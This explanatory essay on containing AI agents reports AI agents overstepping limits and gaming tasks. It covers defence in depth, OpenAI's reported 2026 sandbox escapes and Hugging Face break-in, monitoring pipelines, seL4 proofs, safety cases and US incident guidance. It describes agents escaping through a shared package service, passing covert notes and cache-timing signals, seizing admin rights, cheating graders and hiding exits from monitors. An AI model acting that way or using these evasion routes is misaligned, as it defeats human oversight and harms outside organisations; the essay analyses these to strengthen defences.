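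Before release, OpenAI's staff use the model for real work, which gives it access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, and the model must first pass tests of its alignment and of how easy it is to monitor. After release, the company also faces hostile users, so investigators look for patterns across several accounts that no single conversation would reveal. OpenAI gives only vetted specialists access to some of the model's strongest abilities in cyber defence and biology.

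The shift makes sense because a sealed model is no use to customers. But the shift replaces the layer that depends least on a model's judgement with layers that depend on it more. Alignment is a property of the model itself, and the classifiers are usually models too. OpenAI reports that monitoring works better when a model's written reasoning reveals that it intends to cheat. If training taught a model both to cheat and to leave that intention out of its reasoning, alignment and monitoring would fail together. Customers can restore some of the lost independence by running the released model in their own sandboxes.

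### Layers that need one another

Some layers can't work alone. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the barriers around nuclear material aren't independent, because they only detect or delay an intruder and someone then has to respond. The same applies to an AI monitor and the switch that stops the model. Suppose a monitor notices 90% of dangerous jobs, the person on duty makes the right decision 90% of the time, and the switch works 99.9% of the time. If each figure holds whatever happened at the earlier steps, together they stop

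$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.999 \approx 0.81$$

or 81% of the dangerous jobs. A nearly perfect switch adds little if the monitor and the person before it are mediocre.

OpenAI has built such a switch, called Control Room, for its research computers. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each research job has an identification number, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone cancels the job, its output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request. OpenAI put the check in that software because it has few, uniform paths through its code, whereas researchers constantly change their own programs. This is close to Littlewood and Rushby's simple channel, at least for stopping a job, but deciding when to stop one is much harder to verify.

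In September 2026, before Control Room was announced, OpenAI's monitoring system detected within 15 minutes that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot. A person began investigating three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞 the job didn't stop for another two and a half hours. A faster shutdown switch would have reduced only the part of that delay that staff didn't spend deciding. OpenAI now stops a research job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so stopping the job no longer requires a human decision in that one kind of event.

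OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job that uses agents. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that these are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more able. OpenAI's engineers have to anticipate weaknesses that may appear only in the next model, while a nuclear engineer can often name the floods and fires that would defeat several levels of protection.

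### Can extra layers do harm?

Layers can hide each other's faults. If a sandbox blocks every forbidden deletion, a company may not notice that its new model attempts ten times as many as the old one. If the model never attempts any, the company may not notice that the sandbox has stopped working. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, called this the fallacy of defence in depth. One failed layer has no visible effect, so failures can accumulate until the last layer fails.

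How long a silent fault lasts depends on how often someone tests the layer. If a layer breaks at a rate of $\lambda$ per year and engineers test it every $T$ years, repairing any fault they find, the share of time during which it is broken is roughly

$$U \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

provided that $\lambda T$ is small. A filter that breaks once in ten years on average will be out of action about 5% of the time with yearly tests and about 0.1% with weekly ones. An engineer who counts on the filter to miss one attack in a thousand would be badly wrong if the company tested it only once a year.

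AI agents add some dormant faults. Anthropic's engineers warn that a planted instruction saved in an agent's memory can return every time the agent starts. They also warn that the owner of a remote tool can change how it behaves after a company has approved it, so a single test before installation isn't enough.

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, made a broader objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and in which trouble spreads too fast for people to intervene. Safety devices add more parts and interactions. In 1966, a metal plate that designers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

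In a simpler case from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who install a fire suppression system must then consider what happens if it fails. Layers around AI agents can also interfere with each other, as when Claude Cowork's virtual machine shut out companies' security software. Anthropic's engineers describe a similar risk with helper agents. One agent can read a stranger's text and pass the main agent a summary of only the facts. But if the main agent trusts the summary more than the original text, it is more likely to follow any instruction that remains in the summary.

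Perrow's objection is strongest against layers that add complicated components. A company that withdraws an agent's permission to delete files adds no new part that could fail. A new proxy, a reviewing model and a system for approving exceptions all add parts that could fail, and their designers should have to show that the protection is worth the extra complexity.

People may also take less care because they know other layers exist. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that guards may neglect their duty when they expect colleagues to catch an intruder, and that organisations may use added protection as a reason to take bigger risks. If a new layer prevents nine accidents in ten and a company then gives its agents ten times as many risky jobs, the company will have as many accidents as before. The extra work done may justify that decision,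 but the company can't count the layer as a gain in safety.

None of this justifies using only one layer, since that layer would have faults too. Instead, engineers usually test and monitor each layer separately. They can switch the other layers off in a test environment and see what the remaining one stops. In ordinary use, they can record which layer caught each dangerous action. If the sandbox stops something the model should never have tried, the model has failed, and someone should investigate even though no harm was done. OpenAI has adopted this rule and investigates any breach of a safeguard, whether or not it caused harm.

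The IAEA is stricter and doesn't accept other levels as a reason to keep a plant running when one is missing. It normally expects all levels to be available whenever the reactor is producing power. After the agent reached the chatbot in September, OpenAI similarly paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause. It also added a cut-off in each of two independent layers.

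## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The news prompted a wave of similar admissions from other developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI published the main account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August alongside a longer technical report.

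### From a package service to Hugging Face

OpenAI runs its agents' code in sandboxes, and it had cut many of these off from the internet. They could still connect to a package service that OpenAI hosted, because agents sometimes need to install software packages. Many agents shared this service, which could reach the internet to fetch the packages. Between May and July, agents used it to get out of their sandboxes and to exchange messages. The dates below come from OpenAI's account and its technical report.

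| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training received a task that it couldn't do without the internet. It tried to get out through the package service and failed, but left a file there. |
| 12–13 May | An agent left a note in the service for other agents. Others found such notes and added their own. |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service. Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the messages and reaching the internet. |
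| 26 June | Agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator rights over the service. |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the test, but the staff on call advised that they needn't stop it. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, withdrew the agents' credentials and resumed testing. |
| 8 July | Agents were on the internet and exchanging messages again. |
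| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster. An alert about unusual activity started an investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, informed Hugging Face and blocked the test from running. |

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production workers, the programs that process its datasets. They took full control of at least one production machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. At OpenAI, they reached secrets stored with its cloud services. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

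The network boundary failed because its designers had allowed a connection to a service for downloading packages. As with any allowlist entry, this gave the agents access to everything else the service could do. The boundary between agents failed through the same service. Their shared credentials let them write files to it, so they could start exchanging notes without exploiting a software flaw.

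METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, investigated separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. The evidence on the missed warnings of May and June comes from OpenAI and from advisers it engaged to check its findings, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

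### Barriers that agents defeated, and barriers that weren't there

An agent can defeat a barrier that is working as designed, get through a misconfigured one, or face no barrier because the testers deliberately left it out. These cases support different conclusions about containment.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions a similar disclosure by Meta, and *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) mentions attacks on websites by Google's Gemini. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has counted unsanctioned actions in its own runs.

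| Case | What happened | State of the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face | Defeated, through previously unknown flaws in the package service |
| Anthropic, disclosed 30 July | Models breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests | Misconfigured |
| Meta | Models accessed real organisations during evaluations | Unclear |
| Google | Gemini attacked some websites | Unclear |
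| AISI | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training contacted an outside chatbot | Misconfigured |

In the July case, OpenAI also deliberately left out some protections. The test measures how well a model can hack, so OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that stop customers from using its models for hacking. Its monitors for misbehaviour weren't running on the test either.

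Only the July case is clear evidence that agents can defeat a working barrier. The mentions of Meta and Google are too brief to show what failed there. AISI's count can't show whether a barrier failed, so it is more useful as evidence of how agents behave. If the 19 actions had been spread randomly across the 122 runs, they would have occurred in about 18 of them. They occurred in 10, which suggests that an agent that oversteps once is more likely to do so again in the same run.

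### Ordinary engineering faults

Some people see these breaches as common mistakes that we already know how to fix. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes significant gaps in monitoring and governance.

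An OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the leaders who handled the crash in early July didn't know about the message exchange. Green adds that OpenAI rebuilt the package service without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw to take over the machine running the service. Separate credentials, timely repairs and a clear rule about who can stop a test would have prevented much of this.

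In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote that sandboxing is harder than outsiders suppose but still tractable, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

Repairing flaws promptly wouldn't have closed the exit itself, though, because the package service's developer didn't know about the ones the agents found. The remedies OpenAI applied after July also proved incomplete. By mid-August, it had strengthened isolation, reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports, but a model still escaped in September. The headline summary of Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) calls the upgrades insufficient.

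OpenAI had kept a few connections for measurements, logs and authentication. When it later set agents to attack these connections, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one and gained limited forms of internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Each weakness may have been ordinary, but there were evidently many, and OpenAI can't count on them going unnoticed when more than a thousand agents can search continuously.

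The more dependable remedy, which engineers have also always known about, is to have fewer connections, but this is burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world. He doubted that the extra security would be worth it.

### Agents that share a service

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues that isolating agents one by one fails when they can influence each other through shared services. The July incident fits this argument closely. Each agent had its own sandbox, but they could all write to the same place, so one agent's discovery could help all the others.

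Two agents that can exchange files can each obey "no sending after reading" and still leak a file together, because one can read it and pass it to the other to send. A company therefore has to treat such agents as a single agent with all their access combined. Sharing also makes the sandboxes' failures dependent, because the next agent only has to read about a way out that took the first agent days to find.

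OpenAI's findings suggest that training can be another path between agents, one that no sandbox covers. When the company rebuilt the service in early July, it cleared the old messages, but agents restored the exchange within days. Those agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first exchange was open, and severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during that training. The company believes the habit began with training exercises in which agents were supposed to cooperate. Wiping a service doesn't remove what a model has already learned in training.

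Giving each agent a separate, read-only copy of the service would have stopped the May exchange, so someone who favours the ordinary-fault explanation could blame OpenAI's poor design. But separate copies wouldn't stop all communication, because agents on the same hardware still share something. In OpenAI's later tests, agents in separate virtual machines signalled to each other through a processor's cache, the small, fast memory shared by programs on one chip. Lampson had described this kind of covert channel half a century earlier.

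A covert channel is less useful than a file service, since both sides have to know the signal and be running on the same hardware, so separate copies would still be a large improvement. But Green's argument implies that patching one service isn't enough. Designers also need to list everything that one agent can change and another can observe, then work out what the whole group could do with its members' combined access. A test of one agent in one sandbox wouldn't show this.

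### The models' conduct

For the incident to happen, the agents also had to try to get out. OpenAI concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to impossible tasks. The cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. OpenAI also found that the model's attempts to cheat had become more frequent during training, and that training had rewarded some of them.

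Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They continued the intrusion because public documents about the test indicated that the grader would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the agents gained nothing from days of intrusion. Other agents declined to take part after seeing what the group was doing.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting the same tasks. OpenAI found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standard instructions and tooling. Such a large effect from a simple change is the strongest evidence for putting conduct first. However, it is the company's own result from one kind of test, and "can fall" suggests that the reduction varies by setting.

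A hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If it had applied to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have joined. This is only an illustration, because the two measures differ, but seven agents with a shared service could have passed on whatever they found. The result also doesn't show that the model had become trustworthy, since its behavior changed with its instructions.

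OpenAI has since warned that passing alignment tests doesn't guarantee a model will behave well in use, according to a report on its 3 December article in РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. More able models can recognise an artificial test and adjust their behaviour to it.

Developers can't always switch on every protection either. A classifier that blocks hacking would defeat the purpose of a test of hacking skill, so such a test depends more on its containment boundary than a product does. But instructions to stay within the task needn't spoil the measurement. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken, which would remove one cause of escapes without weakening any boundary.

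Better-behaved agents would have made fewer attempts to get past the boundary in this incident, and those attempts would have been harmless if the boundary had been stronger. Because one agent's success can spread to the whole group, the boundary has to withstand the worst agent, and improving the average agent doesn't guarantee that.

### Training without the internet

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outbound connections from the research sandboxes and required each workload to run in a small virtual machine. It then removed the package service from that environment. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. The technical report recommends several independent controls for every security goal.

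OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company then built what it calls an offline world, a large store of saved web pages in which models can practise browsing without touching live sites. The store was already in use on 20 September, when a model escaped it through a misconfigured name-lookup service, which translates web addresses into network addresses. Cutting off the internet thus depends on many separate settings, and one wrong setting was enough to let the model out. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed.

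OpenAI paused this training for 11 days and had groups of agents, running on its models with the strongest hacking skills, attack the environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws and ways out of virtual machines, as well as the signals through shared hardware. According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. This is a weaker result than finding no route, because if an exit exists but using it would trigger an alarm, safety depends on a person or program stopping the agent in time.

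Training resumed on 1 October inside OpenAI's nested boundaries. The outermost boundary, a network perimeter around the whole cluster, responds to Green's concern because it contains the agents as a group even if they communicate. OpenAI intends to keep this training off the live internet until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't described those safeguards. OpenAI considers the internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", which leaves room for exceptions, and the agents used an exception to escape in July.

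### Replaying the incident

OpenAI also concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, and extended its monitoring to most uses of its advanced models. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the monitoring starts with simple probes that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. When a probe flags something, another model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and actions. If that model also flags a concern, an investigating agent examines the full history. For sensitive work, an automated investigation then compares that history with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

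OpenAI doesn't yet know how well the probes detect unfamiliar misbehaviour, so it also passes on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. If the probes missed some new behaviour completely, it would have to occur about 60 times before the sampling had a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The sampling might be adequate for catching a habit shared by hundreds of agents, but it would probably miss a single dangerous act.

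In October, OpenAI tested this system on a replay of the activity recorded in July. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company believes its staff could have stopped the agents well before they reached outside services.

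Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation. During its investigation, OpenAI had also used hindsight to improve its monitoring of the kinds of behaviour in this incident. If those improvements carried over to the system used in the replay, the test measured how well the system recognises a known attack, and it may do worse on a new one.

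Staff also have to act on an alarm. On 27 June they received one, connected it with the right test and let the test continue. Under the rules OpenAI adopted afterwards, responders to the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September, shutdown came two and a half hours after the alarm. Even at that pace, a warning 30 hours ahead would have been early enough. The replay is therefore good evidence that monitoring would have helped in July if someone had acted on the warning.

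Outsiders may soon be able to test such claims. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The company has since signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

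## How can anyone check that a boundary holds?

An outside assessor can judge a boundary by checking a proof that it works, attacking it, or studying its record in use. A proof covers everything the contained component could do, but only if the proof's assumptions are true. Attacking the boundary tests the real system, though only against the attackers available at the time. The record shows how the boundary performed in real work, but leaves out any failures that nobody noticed.

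### The seL4 kernel

Anderson's panel wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely. The best-known attempt to build one is seL4, an operating-system kernel from the Australian research institute NICTA. It allocates memory and processor time, passes messages between programs and does little else. Programs need a capability token for each resource they use.

In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues presented a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do only what its specification allows. A computer program checked every step of the proof. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the code, and work on the proof uncovered another 144.

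Code that matches its specification still isn't secure if the specification lets programs interfere with one another. The researchers therefore went on to prove theorems about isolation. One of these, from 2011, concerns integrity. Let $s(x)$ be the contents of memory location $x$ before program $c$ takes a step, and $s'(x)$ the contents afterwards. Then

$$c \text{ has no authority to change } x \;\Rightarrow\; s'(x) = s(x)$$

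This holds whatever $c$ does, even if a hostile model just wrote it. A 2013 theorem on secrecy shows that a program without the right authority can't distinguish runs that differ only in their secrets, the same kind of runs that Finkbeiner's formula compares.

The theorems assume a description of the processor that a real processor may not match. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that let programs read memory the processor should have kept from them. The proofs also assume that network cards and similar devices, which can write directly to memory, write only where they should.

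The theorems also depend on who holds which tokens. If designers had used seL4 to isolate OpenAI's agents in July but connected them all to one package service, the kernel would have let the agents exchange notes through that service. The kernel would still have worked as proved, because the designers had permitted the connection.

The secrecy theorem doesn't model time, so it doesn't rule out signals that one program sends by making another run faster or slower. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents sent timing signals of this kind through a processor's cache.

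Proof also takes a lot of work. Klein and colleagues estimate that verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, or one for every 435 lines of code. At that rate, a kernel of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. Engineers can avoid most of this work by running an ordinary, unverified Linux system inside one seL4 partition. The proof then covers the partition's boundary but not the software inside it.

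### A helicopter with a hostile camera

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, tried this on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Early on, a red team hired to attack the system could take over the helicopter fairly easily. Engineers then rebuilt its mission computer's software on seL4. They put the camera's software and its Linux system in one partition and critical functions in others, and allowed only the connections they had listed.

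In 2015, the red team started with control of the camera's partition, more access than a real attacker could expect, and had six weeks to break out. Kathleen Fisher, the programme's founding manager, told Quanta Magazine in 2016 that the team could wreck the camera software but couldn't disturb the rest of the helicopter.

The exercise tested what the proof had assumed, including the real processor and the engineers' configuration, so the two together are much better evidence than either alone. But it was a single campaign by one human team. We can infer little from it about how a thousand agents would do in the same six weeks, and an attack from one starting point doesn't test the others. The engineers also had an easy component to isolate, because a camera doesn't need to command the rotors. A coding agent needs packages, a project's files and somewhere to deliver its work, and the kernel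 would have to allow a connection for each.

### Why a passed test expires

AI models are now among the attackers. In a 2026 benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, models escaped containers with known misconfigurations but didn't solve the hardest scenarios. In September 2026, testers found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine did not contain a model with strong hacking skills. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped virtual machines its engineers had hardened.

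If a model tries to escape a sandbox 1,000 times and always fails, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.3%, by the $3/n$ rule. That figure applies only to that model and that sandbox. A newer model that can combine two minor flaws might succeed on its first attempt, and the old result can't be used to predict this because the trials tested a different model.

The sandbox may also get weaker as outsiders publish flaws in the software it uses and staff add connections to it. A test report should therefore name the model, the configuration and the date, and a company should treat the report as outdated when the model or configuration changes or someone publishes a relevant flaw.

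OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it was investing in automated tests in which its models would continuously attack the company's boundaries. By November, teams of its strongest models were trying to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from, according to OpenAI.

For the tests it described in October, OpenAI gave the agents isolated copies of its infrastructure, along with code and configuration details, according to Diario TI. Agents with that much information have an advantage over a model in training, which must find out for itself how its surroundings work, so if they fail to get past a boundary, that is stronger evidence that it holds. But a copy can differ from the live system in a setting that matters. A misconfigured name-lookup service let a model out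 in September, and a test on a copy would have revealed the mistake only if the copy had it too.

The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression program, and the flaw affected other software, including Node.js and Envoy. OpenAI has fixed and disclosed flaws in several virtual machines. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators had not verified all of the company's fixes.

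Continuous tests can miss weaknesses if the attacking models are older than the model inside the boundary. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that guidelines OpenAI published in September address this with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The checkpoints attack the environment in which that model is training, but only after a safety analysis. The guidelines also call for attacks on every service the model could reach, including the store of saved web pages.

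This test works only if the checkpoint tries its hardest to get out, though. If it found an exit and didn't report it, the boundary would appear to hold. OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds above which a run can't continue. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't show that a particular model tried its hardest.

### What a clean record is worth

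An operating record has a similar weakness, because it contains only what the monitors caught. Suppose a company runs an agent on $n$ jobs and detects no escape. If the monitors catch a share $d$ of escapes, detected escapes happen at a rate of $pd$ per job, where $p$ is the true escape rate. The usual 95% bound then becomes

$$p \;\le\; \frac{3}{dn}$$

With 10,000 clean jobs and monitors that catch 90% of escapes, the escape rate is below about one in 3,000. If the monitors catch only 10%, the limit rises to one in 333. If nobody has measured $d$, the fraction of escapes the monitors catch, the record doesn't support any figure.

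A company can estimate $d$ by staging escapes and counting how many its monitors catch. It can also plant canaries, such as a false password where no agent should look, so that any use of one reveals an agent that has left its limits. The record of what agents did must also survive, and OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, where they can't be changed later.

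Since the July break-in, OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and to internal use of Codex, according to Business Today. Wider monitoring may increase the number of recorded incidents even if the models behave no worse, so a rise alone would not show that safety had declined. For the same reason, the lower count from before July is weak evidence that boundaries held then.

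A record with no escapes could also mean that no agent tried, so a record of blocked attempts is more informative.

### Safety cases

An assessor still has to combine a proof about a kernel, a month of attacks and a year of logs into one judgement. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI now requires for research jobs with agents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about deploying a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

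A safety case has a claim, evidence, and reasons why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent work on its website unattended. It claims that, during this work, the agent will not send customer records outside the company. The argument is that a serious leak requires the agent to read the records, send them out and avoid interruption:

| Reason to believe the claim | Evidence | Assumption |
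|---|---|---|
| The agent can't read customer records, because its virtual machine holds only the website's code | The configuration, and failed attempts to open other files | Nobody has copied real records into the project, for example as test data |
| If it does read some, it can't send them out, because a proxy connects it only to a package service | Failed attacks by a model at least as able as the agent | The package service does nothing except supply packages |
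| If it finds a way to send them, someone stops it before much has left | Drills with staged escapes | The monitors notice, and staff or an automatic switch act in time |

The assumption about the package service is the most likely to fail. This assumption failed in July, when agents used such a service to exchange notes and reach the internet, and a similar one failed when a Cowork user's documents left through Anthropic's own service. Blocking a thousand attempts to reach forbidden sites wouldn't support the assumption, because the danger comes from the service agents are allowed to use. The company could replace that service with a read-only copy of approved packages that has no outside connection. Assessors could then check the assumption by inspecting one machine.

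The claim also covers only the agent working inside the sandbox in its current context. The agent's code will eventually run on the live website, outside the sandbox and possibly with access to customer records. Showing that this code is safe requires a separate argument, and so does any change of context, such as a new model or a connector to the company's chat service.

People can write a safety case without thinking hard about the danger. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the relevant hazards, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe after some thirty years of successful service, instead of using the analysis to test that assumption.

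On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the later use of a model by staff or customers.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a review in which several senior managers, including research leaders, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would examine the safety case for a training run, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would reflect this. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time.

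Separate vetoes help because one sceptic can stop a run. But all these managers work for a company that wants the run to go ahead, and some of them lead the research. The Nimrod's reviewers also had reason to expect a reassuring answer. An outside assessor with access to the evidence would guard against that expectation better than another internal approval.

### The US guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents might get out of control during training or testing. The agencies are NIST, which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The document uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI because a recent executive order requires agencies to do so, as ExecutiveGov's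 *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

The practices follow the course of an incident. The examples for the last four stages come from a summary by The Vanguard USA, a news site.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Give agents only the access their tasks need, use each environment once, and send network traffic through a monitored gateway with an allowlist |
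| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Plant canaries, and have people and AI systems attack the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and keeping evidence. 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Preserve the model and its environment, and plan for monitors that break or that someone tampers with |
| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before agents resume | Confirm that logs, allowlists and shutdown switches work |
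| Report | 8. Working with affected parties. 9. Notifying the government. 10. Informing the public | Share near-misses as well as incidents with the agencies |

The agencies tell developers to design controls expecting that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This applies Anderson's assumption of a hostile user to a developer's own model. The agencies also want developers to identify and restrict ways an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model without monitoring. Either would let the agent keep running outside the boundary after someone had shut down the original job.

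Before using a control, developers should have both people and AI systems attack it. The agencies advise using AI attackers only where actions outside the test's limits couldn't harm critical systems. That supports testing on isolated copies, because an AI attacker that breaks through a live boundary has escaped containment.

Practice 7 addresses a mistake OpenAI made in July. The company rebuilt the package service and resumed testing, and the agents were back on the internet within days. The preparation stage includes outside auditors and allows runs to start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

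The agencies define a control incident as an event in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies count an action as instructed even if an outsider planted the instruction. By this definition, the break-in at Hugging Face was a control incident, but the upload of the Cowork user's documents was not. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

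This distinction is more useful for judging a model's conduct than for judging a boundary, which has to hold in both cases. A company that counted only control incidents would leave out every failure that began with prompt injection. It would also have to find out who or what prompted the agent before it could classify a leak.

The practices give developers a list of things to check, but no standard for how long a boundary should withstand an attack or what kind of model should carry out the attack. The agencies leave a common severity scale for future work. The reports they want about AI control incidents are voluntary, although existing laws may require a company to report a breach. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), a security executive's opinion piece, objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. Practice 8 does cover affected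 parties, and developers are supposed to set up channels for outsiders to report problems. But the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test agents, and a company in Hugging Face's position would find less in the guidance about defending itself.

Britain's AISI is at an earlier stage. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published four days before the US guidance, it judged that AI had advanced faster than several practices for managing risk. AISI doesn't intend to impose requirements, but hopes to develop practices that could later inform formal standards.

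### Functional-safety standards

Makers of cars, aircraft and industrial machines already have formal standards for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Standards bodies have been extending these standards to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts uses of AI by how closely the AI is involved in a safety function. The uses range from AI that makes decisions inside the function to AI that has no part in it and is kept separate so that it can't interfere.

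TR 5469 also sorts AI technology by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to it, can fill the gaps with additional methods, or have no adequate method. A large language model probably belongs in the last group, so its developers would have a much better chance of showing that it is properly separated than that it is fit to perform a safety function. Winther and Fredriksen similarly advise using AI safely rather than demanding safe AI. TR 5469 gives only guidance, but ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, that would set requirements.

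ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, where separation often isn't possible because the AI has to recognise pedestrians. Developers must derive requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements and control the quality of the training and test data. They must also present an assurance argument, essentially a safety case, and keep monitoring the component after the car is on sale.

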